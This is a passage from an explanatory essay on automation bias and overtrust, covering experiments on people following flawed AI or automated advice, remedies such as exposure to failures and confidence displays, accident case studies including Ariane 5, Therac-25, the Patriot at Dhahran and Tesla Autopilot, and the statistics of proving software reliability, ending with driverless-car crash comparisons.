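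Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. The physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half received sound advice throughout, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Average diagnostic scores were 85% in the first group and 73% in the second, so the training did not protect the physicians from bad advice. The experiment had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether they would have done better alone.

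Shaw and Nave (2026) found a similar result with many more people, using reasoning puzzles. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, they secretly varied whether an AI assistant gave right or wrong answers. Participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without an assistant when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made participants more confident, even after errors. Paying for correct answers and giving feedback improved performance, but wrong answers from the assistant still hurt it.

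How people supervise AI in their own work is less clear. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) examined the use of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They may have become complacent, or may have learned that watching the work and stepping in is more useful than approving every action. The data come from Claude Code's developer and do not show how many dangerous actions users missed. In any case, programmers can often undo a change, which air traffic controllers can't.

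### When people trust too little

Supervisors can also reject automation that would have helped them. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business school applicants would do as students. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts, including its mistakes. They were less likely than the others to choose the model for forecasts that would earn them money, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

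This seems to contradict the experiments on automation bias, but Dietvorst's participants saw how each forecast turned out, so the model's mistakes were obvious. A supervisor who misses a failure often gets no such feedback. The same person could therefore abandon a good tool after seeing it make one error, yet keep relying on a bad one because nobody notices its errors.

Studies disagree on whether frequent false alarms lead people to ignore true ones. In a laboratory experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If 25% were true, for example, they responded to roughly 25% of them and so would have missed many real emergencies.

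Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for this effect in real air traffic, using records of 495 conflict alerts at American en route centers. About 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centers. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that the additional unanswered alerts were true or that these controllers responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

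The two results can both be right. Bliss's participants had little information besides the alarm, whereas controllers could see the aircraft on radar and judge for themselves. If this explains the difference, false alerts are more tolerable while controllers are still separating aircraft themselves. If a program took over that work and controllers only responded to alerts, they would be more like Bliss's participants, and the reassuring result from 2009 might no longer hold.

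### Which remedies work

Telling people that they are responsible has had mixed results. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they made pilots accountable for their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held students accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and both groups made fewer errors. Perhaps professional pilots already feel responsible, so a reminder helps them less.

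In the other experiment described in Skitka's NASA report, adding a second person did not significantly improve performance. The experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which a "pilot" flew and a "co-pilot" helped watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six events (31%) because the aid failed to report them. If both members of a pair had missed 31% independently, the pair would have missed only about 10%.

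Some of the students also saw the word "Verify" next to each of the aid's instructions, which made no difference. Training them that they must verify every instruction made no statistically significant difference either. But teaching them about automation bias itself reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six to 2.59. It did not reduce omission errors, as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported when they published the crew study. This makes some sense, because a missing instruction, unlike a wrong one, gives people nothing to question.

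Seeing a system fail seems to work better than being warned. In Manzey's second experiment, half the students saw the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it made another at the end, two of these 44 students followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. The early failure lowered the first group's trust. It recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but these students kept checking thoroughly after that.

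Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that training cannot prevent automation bias. These results don't really contradict that, since they show a large reduction rather than prevention, and the experiment lasted only hours. Controllers might need to see failures regularly throughout their careers. Airport security does something similar by inserting images of fictitious weapons into screeners' X-rays. Showing fake conflicts on a live radar display would be too dangerous, but a simulator could include realistic failures of the separation program, mixed with long periods in which it works perfectly.

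Explanations don't reliably reduce overreliance on an AI. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Apparently, a fluent explanation can give people another reason to stop checking. But in maze-solving experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), explanations reduced overreliance when they made it much easier to see whether the AI was right. "Turn left because this minimizes predicted risk" gives an air traffic controller nothing to verify, but a line on the display showing where the aircraft will be in five minutes, and which other aircraft it will pass, lets her compare the plan with what she can see.

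Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs such as one that made people decide for themselves before seeing the AI's answer. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people liked them least. They also take time, so they suit a manager reviewing departure times better than a controller with two minutes to prevent a collision.

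Supervisors also need to know how accurate the system is at the current task. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots in a simulator an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Some knew only the aid's overall reliability, while others had a display showing the aid's current confidence in its diagnosis. Those with the display had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse an action that wasn't working. Such a display counters trust transfer, because a pilot who sees that confidence in a diagnosis is low has less need to judge it by the aid's general record.

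Such displays are useful only if the confidence figure is accurate and the person can do better than the program when it is low. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that people appropriately relied more on an AI's predictions when its stated confidence was high. But their final decisions were no more accurate, partly because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them. A controller whose program shows only 60% confidence about a conflict in heavy weather can better judge how far to trust it, but this makes the aircraft safer only if she has the time, information and practice to separate them herself.

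## What has happened when success in one setting was taken as proof for another?

In several well-known accidents, a system with a good record failed in a new setting because its earlier success had depended on conditions that no longer held, such as a slower rocket or a mechanical safety lock. Nobody checked in time what would happen without them. Investigators documented reliance on the earlier record most clearly for the Ariane 5 rocket. For the Patriot missile and Tesla's Autopilot, that reliance is largely inferred.

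### Ariane 5's first flight

Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket, which was uncrewed, swerved, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight, on June 4, 1996. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in the two guidance units that measured the rocket's motion. Their design and software were almost the same as on Ariane 4, which had never had this failure.

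The software included a routine that aligned the units before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after liftoff. This let Ariane 4 restart an interrupted countdown quickly, but Ariane 5 had no use for it. The routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. If the number grew in proportion, a value of 8,000 on Ariane 4 would have been 40,000 on Ariane 5, too large to fit.

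When the conversion failed, the backup unit shut down. The active unit ran the same software and shut down a fraction of a second later. It sent out diagnostic data. The main computer treated this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

Engineers had noticed that seven variables could cause this kind of error. They protected four but not the other three, including this one, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed the values would stay well within range. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against flight paths. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the units' requirements.

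In 1992, the project also decided to leave the real guidance units out of its full flight simulations, partly because it considered them already fully qualified. The Board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that separate tests, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated the units for this rocket, which comes close to an official finding of overtrust. The Board was less sure why the unneeded routine had been kept, writing that people "presumably" thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

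The Board concluded that a ground test would have exposed the fault. Engineers would have fed a unit simulated acceleration signals for Ariane 5's flight path while a turntable imitated the rocket's rotation. Later simulations with the real flight path reproduced the fault.

The Ariane 5 inquiry board wrote that the failed conversion did not by itself cause the loss, although the headline of SIAM News' *Inquiry Board Traces Ariane 5 Failure to Overflow Error* attributes the loss to it. The specification for the rocket's inertial reference units also required them to shut down after any software error. That rule is sensible for random hardware faults, which rarely strike both units at once, but an error in software that the units share will stop both of them.

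### The Therac-25 radiation machine

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for cancer patients, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. There was never an official investigation. Leveson and Turner (1993) give the fullest account in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, which draws on lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. They had to infer much of their account of how AECL developed the software.

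The Therac-25's predecessors, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, added a computer to machines that hospitals had already used without one. The computer was a convenience, and the machines kept their hardware interlocks, which prevented treatment when the equipment was in the wrong position. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer, reused some of the older software, and replaced many of the interlocks with software checks. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times that of electron treatment, and a metal filter normally weakened the beam before it reached the patient, so a mistake could be very serious.

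In March 1986, an operator at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then went back and corrected it. The machine stopped almost at once, displaying a dose far below the one prescribed and the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain. She was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient died five months later. Simulations after the accident suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) instead of the prescribed 180.

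By then, this machine had treated more than 500 patients in two years without a serious accident. Leveson's *Medical Devices* (1995), an appendix to her book *Safeware*, reports that the Therac-20 contained the same software error, but that its interlocks had prevented any injuries. The Therac-20's clean record therefore reflected both the software and the interlocks. As with a planning tool whose bad recommendations managers reject, the outcomes revealed little about what the software would do alone. A count of how often the interlocks had been triggered would have been more useful.

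In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL assumed that extensive testing, some of it "under field conditions", had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the analysis. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, with no justification. If that figure was per treatment, and each of the 11 machines in use gave 30 treatments a day on 250 days a year, AECL should have expected one such error about every 3,000 years.

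Leveson concludes that AECL assumed the software was safe because it was reliable. AECL's safety analysis supports her conclusion, since it gives past testing as a reason to ignore software errors. But it doesn't give the Therac-20's record as the reason for removing the interlocks, so that explanation remains an inference.

Leveson thinks standard testing would probably have missed the known faults, because the program's design made it so hard to test. But an analysis that included the software could have shown that a single programming error might cause a fatal dose, and that risk was reason enough to keep the interlocks.

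Patients' injuries also provided evidence before the Tyler accident. AECL had heard about an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985 and blamed a faulty switch. When a clinic in Yakima, Washington, reported a possible overdose, AECL replied in February 1986 that this was impossible and that there had been no other incidents. After tests found nothing wrong with the Tyler machine, the clinic put it back into service on April 7, and it overdosed another patient four days later.

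### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, a Patriot air-defense battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 Americans. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the investigative agency of the US Congress, traces the failure to how the computer kept time.

The Army originally designed the Patriot for use in Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 mph, and expected it to stay in one place for only a few hours. Scuds flew at about 3,750 mph, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

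After the radar detected a missile, the computer used the missile's speed and the time to predict where to look for it next. Its clock counted tenths of a second. To convert the count into seconds, the computer had to multiply by one tenth, which has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. It stored numbers in only 24 bits, so it cut the fraction short. GAO's figures imply that this lost about 0.0000000954 seconds for every tenth of a second. After 100 hours, the error was

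100 × 3,600 × 10 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

GAO estimated that this shifted the radar's search area by about 687 meters. The system would lose a Scud once the shift reached about 137 meters, after 20 hours of running. The same flaw hardly mattered in the setting the Army originally had in mind. Four hours of running would give an error of about 0.014 seconds, in which an aircraft flying at 1,500 mph moves only 9 meters.

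Army officials told GAO they had assumed that users were not running the system for eight hours or more at a time. Carrying that assumption over from the old setting is not quite the same as trusting a good record, and GAO does not identify an earlier success that anyone relied on, so calling it overtrust is an interpretation.

There was clear evidence beforehand. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data showed that the search area had shifted by 20% after eight hours, and the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. Since the shift grew steadily, it would reach 50% after

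8 × 50/20 = 20 hours.

GAO found that officials did not use the data to work this out. They wrote corrected software, and on February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how many hours was too long. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in about a minute. The new software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

The Army had little performance data of its own because American commanders decided not to attach recorders to the Patriots, fearing the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use recorders, which is how the Army learned of the problem.

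The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* relayed a report that a computer failure had "paralyzed" the system. According to GAO, the computer kept running but searched the wrong part of the sky. That is more worrying, because operators would probably have noticed a paralyzed computer. But GAO did not show that a correctly working Patriot would have hit the Scud.

### Autopilot in Williston and Mountain View

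In the Tesla Autopilot crashes, drivers relied on the system in conditions it was not suited to. Autopilot can keep a car in its lane and at a set speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time.

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot near Williston, Florida, drove at 74 mph into the side of a truck that was turning left across the highway. Neither the Tesla nor its driver braked, and the driver died. The day was clear and the road dry, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the National Transportation Safety Board calculated that the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds before the crash.

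Tesla had not designed Autopilot to detect crossing traffic. According to the manual, the steering function was for highways with entry and exit ramps, where vehicles rarely cross. The highway near Williston had ordinary intersections, but the car did not prevent the driver from using Autopilot there. Trouble-free miles on roads with ramps would have given him almost no evidence of how Autopilot would respond to a truck turning across his path.

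The NTSB named two probable causes: the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It added that Autopilot's design contributed to the overreliance by letting the Tesla driver stop paying attention for long periods. Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes and detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time.

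This is strong evidence that he relied on Autopilot, but weaker evidence of what he believed about it. Nobody could ask him afterward, and the NTSB cautions that contact with the wheel says little about where a driver's attention is. He had bought the car new in 2015, so perhaps months of uneventful driving had persuaded him that Autopilot could handle any highway. That would fit the laboratory findings on supervision, but the NTSB doesn't list it as a cause.

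Tests could have shown the limitation in advance. NHTSA later tested the Tesla and a Mercedes on a track, and neither responded effectively to vehicles crossing its path. None of the manufacturers NHTSA asked had designed automatic braking for such collisions in models up to 2016, and NHTSA found no defect in Tesla's crash-avoidance systems. The NTSB focused on where drivers could use the automation, and recommended that manufacturers restrict it to the conditions they had designed it for. The two agencies' conclusions don't really conflict, because a system can work as designed and still be unsuitable for a particular road.

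In the second crash, in Mountain View, California, on March 23, 2018, Autopilot steered a Tesla out of its lane and into the area between the highway and an exit ramp. The car hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) again names overreliance as a cause, along with Autopilot's limitations and the driver's distraction, probably by a game on his phone. The car did not monitor the driver effectively, and his injuries were worse because a crash cushion in front of the barrier was already damaged.

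The Nation's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* reports that Autopilot had steered toward the same area days earlier, and that this driver had corrected it in time. He had also told relatives that this had happened there several times. He was therefore not simply generalizing from good experience when he continued to use Autopilot there. He may have expected to catch the mistake again, or he may have been too absorbed in his phone to think about it. In Lee and See's terms, he may have relied on Autopilot at that spot without trusting it there.

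After the Williston crash, Tesla released an update in September 2016 that warned drivers sooner when their hands were off the wheel and disabled Autopilot's steering function for up to an hour after three warnings. But drivers could still use Autopilot on unsuitable roads. In January 2018, two months before the Mountain View crash, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck in Culver City, California, and the NTSB again blamed both the driver's overreliance and Autopilot's design. Fortune (2019) reported that Tesla had still not responded to the NTSB's 2017 recommendation.

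### A shutdown that preserved safety

On August 28, 2023, Britain's air traffic system had a failure much like Ariane 5's, but with no crash. A NATS computer that checks flight plans and passes them to controllers received a plan it could not process. NATS said the system had handled about 15 million plans without this problem.

The flight plan was for a trip from Los Angeles to Paris. Two points on the route, one in North Dakota and one in northern France, had the same code, DVL. To extract the British part of the route, the software needed a point where the flight left British airspace. It matched the code to the point in North Dakota, so the flight seemed to leave British airspace before entering it. The main computer shut down. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds.

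NATS explained in a preliminary report that September that the system had stopped to keep unsafe data from reaching controllers. Controllers still had radar, radios and about four hours of stored flight plans. Staff entered new plans by hand, and NATS cut the number of flights to what they could manage. An independent review for the Civil Aviation Authority later found that the failure had disrupted more than 700,000 passengers, but NATS reported that the airspace had remained safe throughout.

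Here too a test could have exposed the fault, for example with a made-up flight plan that used the same code twice. Passengers faced nothing worse than delays because Britain's controllers could work safely without the computer as long as fewer aircraft took off. Ariane 5, by contrast, could not fly for even a few seconds without guidance. A program that kept aircraft apart would be more like the rocket's guidance than the flight-plan computer, because aircraft already in a sector would still need separating after the program stopped. Shutting it down would be safe only if someone else could take over all of those aircraft at once.

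### What such cases can prove

These accidents are famous because they ended badly, so they don't show how often it is a mistake to rely on an earlier record. Suppose 90% of new control systems contain software from older ones. If reuse made no difference to safety, 90% of the failures would still involve reused software, and a list of failures would make reuse look dangerous. To find out whether it is, researchers would have to compare the failure rates of systems with reused software and systems with new software. New software has its own mistakes, though Leveson argues that a clean rewrite may be safer in many cases.

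Hindsight also makes the missing test look obvious. The Ariane Board wrote that the project's reviews had caught thousands of problems, and that errors like the one that caused the failure are hard to detect. This is a fair defense of engineers who had no warning, but it is weaker in the Patriot and Therac-25 cases, where reports of trouble arrived weeks or months before the deaths.

Better-calibrated trust might not have prevented every accident. If the truck driver at Williston had yielded, or the Patriot's new software had arrived two days earlier, the same overtrust might have done no harm. Leveson and Turner warn that naming a single cause is usually a serious mistake. They also write that the Therac-25 was unusual because it involved coding errors, and that most computer-related accidents come from requirements that leave out or mishandle some condition the system will meet. Ariane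 5 fits this description because its requirements left out the rocket's flight path.

Even so, a few cases are enough to refute the claim that success in one setting proves safety in another. Ariane 5 used its guidance units for the same purpose as Ariane 4, and they still failed. Mathematics and traffic control differ much more than the old and new jobs did in any of these cases, so a program's skill at mathematics is a much less direct guide to how it will run an intersection.

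A good record at other intersections is more relevant, but it can mislead in the same way. Suppose a signal program has run 500 intersections for years, none of them near a railroad, and a city then installs it beside a level crossing. When a train approaches, the signals must first let waiting cars clear the tracks. The program has never had to do this, so its record is no evidence that it can.

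## How much failure-free operation would show that such a system is safe?

A period of failure-free operation shows only that a system probably fails no more than about once in that length of time. If a thousand traffic signals run for a year without a dangerous failure, their program is very unlikely to fail as often as once in a million hours, but no practical trial can show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours. Engineers can claim more if they had good reasons for confidence before the trial began, but the claim then depends on those reasons being sound. Driverless cars have covered enough miles to show that they crash less often than human drivers in the places where they operate, but deaths are still too rare to show whether they also have fewer fatal crashes.

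### Three divided by the hours

Suppose a system has a constant rate of *λ* dangerous failures per hour. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without one is e^(−*λT*), which falls to 5% when *λT* is about 3. If the rate were 3/*T* or higher, a *T*-hour trial would therefore have at least a 95% chance of producing a failure. When the trial produces none, statisticians call 3/*T* the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

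The 95% is the chance that a system with a failure rate of 3/*T* would fail during the trial, not the chance that a system that passes is safe. If a hundred developers each submitted a system with a failure rate of exactly 3/*T*, about five systems would pass by luck, and all of them would be unsafe.

For a test made up of separate questions, the bound is the failure probability *p* at which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, where *n* is the number of questions. If a model gets all 43 problems right on a mathematics test, then

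*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/43) ≈ 6.7%.

The perfect score is compatible with a model that fails one in every 15 problems of the same kind.

A thousand signals running for a year accumulate 1,000 × 8,760 = 8.76 million hours. If none has a dangerous failure, the bound is 3/8,760,000, or about 3.4 in 10 million per hour. At that rate, a country with 100,000 such signals could still have 300 dangerous failures a year.

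Engineers often quote a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for airliners. Showing that a system meets this limit takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is some 342,000 years on one unit or 342 years on a thousand units.

Even a system whose true failure rate is a tenth of the 3/*T* bound has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in *T* hours. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*T*, so the trial has to last more than 50% longer to support the same claim.

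The calculation assumes that the failure rate is constant, that failures occur independently, that somebody notices every failure, and that neither the system nor its conditions will change. The failure rate was not constant for the Patriot battery at Dhahran, because its timing error grew the longer it ran. A thousand batteries restarted every four hours could have built up a long failure-free record without revealing anything about the hundredth hour of continuous operation. Failures can also go unnoticed, because a conflict monitor can hide a traffic-signal program's errors, much as the Therac-20's interlocks hid errors in its software.

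### Why testing alone runs out

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot establish extremely low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one unit and 114 years with 10,000 units. Butler and Finelli thought that budgets would rarely allow more than ten units.

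Fixing each bug as it is found and extrapolating the improvement can still require an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to less than 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued and the program handled ten inputs a second, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

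Testing first finds the bugs that cause failures most often, so each remaining bug takes longer to find, and removing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running.

Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority's output. This could make an extremely reliable system from three ordinary programs if their failures are independent. If each version fails once in a million runs, two or more would then fail together about three times in a trillion runs, or about once in 100 million hours at one run a second. Without independence, the system's chance of failing could be as high as about 1% in an hour.

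Testing can't settle whether versions of a program fail independently. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably produce no joint failure. Testers who concluded that the versions fail independently would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems. If a program receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. A program that chooses a city's signal timings once a day might come close to that saving. One that keeps aircraft apart must respond to new positions every few seconds, so faster testing would save much less time. In both cases, someone has to decide whether each of the program's answers was right.

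Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and acknowledged that cheaper computing had since made far more simulated testing possible. But the more tests engineers run, the more the result depends on whether the simulator is realistic and whether the automatic check of each answer is correct. If there is a 1% chance that the check overlooks a certain kind of dangerous failure, a trillion more tests with the same check won't reduce that chance.

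This does not rule out extremely reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes' downtime a year. Telephone companies knew this from running a great many switches, a method that is of little help to someone deciding whether to turn on a new system.

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that even sympathetic readers wrongly credited them with setting a universal limit, often a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand. They thought it absurd to apply the same limit to a nuclear protection system with a few lines of code and to the huge, interconnected systems of air traffic control.

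### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers know more about a system than how long it has run. Bayesian analysis lets them combine this knowledge with the test results. They first assign a probability to each possible failure rate, then give more weight to the rates that make the observed record likely.

Suppose a city thinks a new signal program is equally likely to be excellent, with one dangerous failure per billion hours, or poor, with one per 10,000 hours. After 30,000 hours without a failure, the probability that it is excellent rises from 50% to about 95%, because a poor program would have had only a 5% chance of such a record.

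Less than four years of operation appears to support a billion-hour claim here because the city had ruled out a mediocre program before the trial began. Suppose instead that the alternative to an excellent program is a mediocre one, with one failure per 10 million hours. The same record then leaves the probability that the program is excellent at 50%, because the mediocre program would almost certainly have passed too.

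Littlewood and Strigini give a similar warning using a more realistic range of possible failure rates. In one version of their calculation, an observer who has seen a program run for 1,000 hours without failure can give it an even chance of surviving another million only if they put that chance at 45.8% before the test. The 1,000 hours add only about four percentage points.

The conclusion is much weaker when almost nothing is known about the program beforehand. Under one way of representing that ignorance, a program that has run for *T* hours without failing has an even chance of running for another *T* hours without failing. To have an even chance of running for a billion more hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failing.

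A developer's track record is one possible source of prior confidence. If all eight of its earlier systems met the target, and nobody knows anything else, a standard formula gives a (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%, chance that the ninth will meet it. That is useful, but it leaves a one in ten chance that the system falls short by an unknown amount. The formula also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

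Their 2011 paper suggests that good development practice is better evidence that a program has no dangerous faults than that it has a particular failure rate. If engineers have sound reasons to be 90% confident that a program is free of such faults, the chance that it will fail dangerously because of one is at most 10%, however long it runs. Such confidence is plausible for a conflict monitor, which checks a few simple conditions, but much harder to justify for a large AI model whose behavior comes from training.

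Experts may also be confident in a claim without having a clear idea of what happens if they are wrong. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, studied how to make cautious claims when an expert has stated only part of a belief. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a warning system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, but says nothing about the other 1%. In the worst case, the system fails on every demand if the expert is wrong, so its overall chance of failure on a given demand is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 1%. That is about a hundred times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the expert's 1% of doubt.

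Prior confidence in a system is still legitimate evidence, and leaving it out can be unrealistic. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, makes this point about driverless cars, since nobody would develop one without many precautions. But its writer, who had worked on a Bayesian analysis of the problem, warns that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on how confident one was beforehand.

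### Which hours count

Hours of operation are evidence about future use only if they match the operational profile, meaning the situations the system will meet and how often it will meet each one. Suppose it snowed during 1% of the year that the thousand signals ran. The record then contains 87,600 hours of operation in snow, so the bound on the failure rate in snow is about 3.4 in 100,000 per hour, a hundred times the overall bound. If a city where it snows 10% of the time adopts the program, the failure rate there could be ten times the original bound and still be consistent with the record.

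Engineers could correct for this if they knew which conditions mattered and how often the program failed in each, but for software they usually don't. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could use test results from one environment to predict a program's reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure how demanding an environment is for software. A heavier truck puts more stress on a bridge, but a program may handle a jammed highway and fail on an empty street where one detector reports a car that isn't there.

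A software update also weakens the earlier evidence. The new version may fix one fault and introduce a worse one, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. Suppose the developer updates the program behind the thousand signals every month. Each version runs for about 730,000 hours in total, so its own record supports a bound no lower than about 4 in a million per hour, twelve times the bound from a full year.

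At least some of the earlier hours can still count as evidence if engineers can show that an update affects only one small, separate part of the system. For example, changing a label on the operator's screen should not alter how the program chooses green lights. This is difficult to show for a retrained AI model, because the same numerical weights contribute to many of its decisions. A developer can repeat the old tests on the new model, but those tests cover only the situations that someone thought to include.

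Running many copies of a program builds up hours quickly, but the copies share its faults. A thousand signals running throughout 2025 would have accumulated 8.76 million hours, none of them on February 29. If the program mishandles leap days, all thousand signals could fail on the same morning in 2028. If the signals are all in one city, they also share the same weather, holidays and power grid, so their hours are less varied than they seem. The backup computer in Britain's flight-plan failure did not help because it ran the same software as the primary.

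Using different programs helps less than one might expect. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for any programmer to handle. If one program loses track of an aircraft during an unusual maneuver, another team's program is more likely to lose it too.

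### The driverless-car record

Driverless cars are the best public example of these calculations, because they have driven many miles on ordinary roads and their crashes can be compared with those of human drivers. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much driving it would take to show that these cars are safe. They started from the 2013 American rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

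| What the driving must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if there are no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The cars' own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| A rate lower than human drivers', if the cars are 20% better | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

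The first row is the 3/*T* bound with miles in place of hours. The mileage in the last row gives the cars an 80% chance of passing if they are 20% better than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves at the time, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe through test driving before selling them.

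They were right about testing before release, but driverless taxis have since accumulated miles much faster than the hundred-car fleet they imagined. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had covered 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025. By the end of March 2026, the total was more than 220 million and growing by over 4 million a week, according to Waymo figures published by EVwire. That is nearly ten times the imagined fleet's pace.

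Large improvements are also easier to demonstrate than small ones. A car 20% safer than human drivers would have about a 9% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, but one 80% safer would have a 55% chance.

Waymo's main peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. It divides crashes into eleven types and compares Waymo's rate for each with that of human drivers. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). According to Human Progress's summary of the study, they also had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists.

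This was Waymo's own study, so independent checks are valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) carried out one for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. Driverless-car companies had to report even trivial bumps, while human drivers often don't report real crashes. The researchers therefore read 736 crash descriptions and kept the 22% in which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police.

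IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. That rate was 68% lower than the human rate in the same areas and years, which implies that human drivers would have had about 200. The count of 64 has a margin of error of about 16 either way, so the reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. This range accounts only for chance, not for mistakes in judging which crashes people would report or in the mileage, which Waymo supplied.

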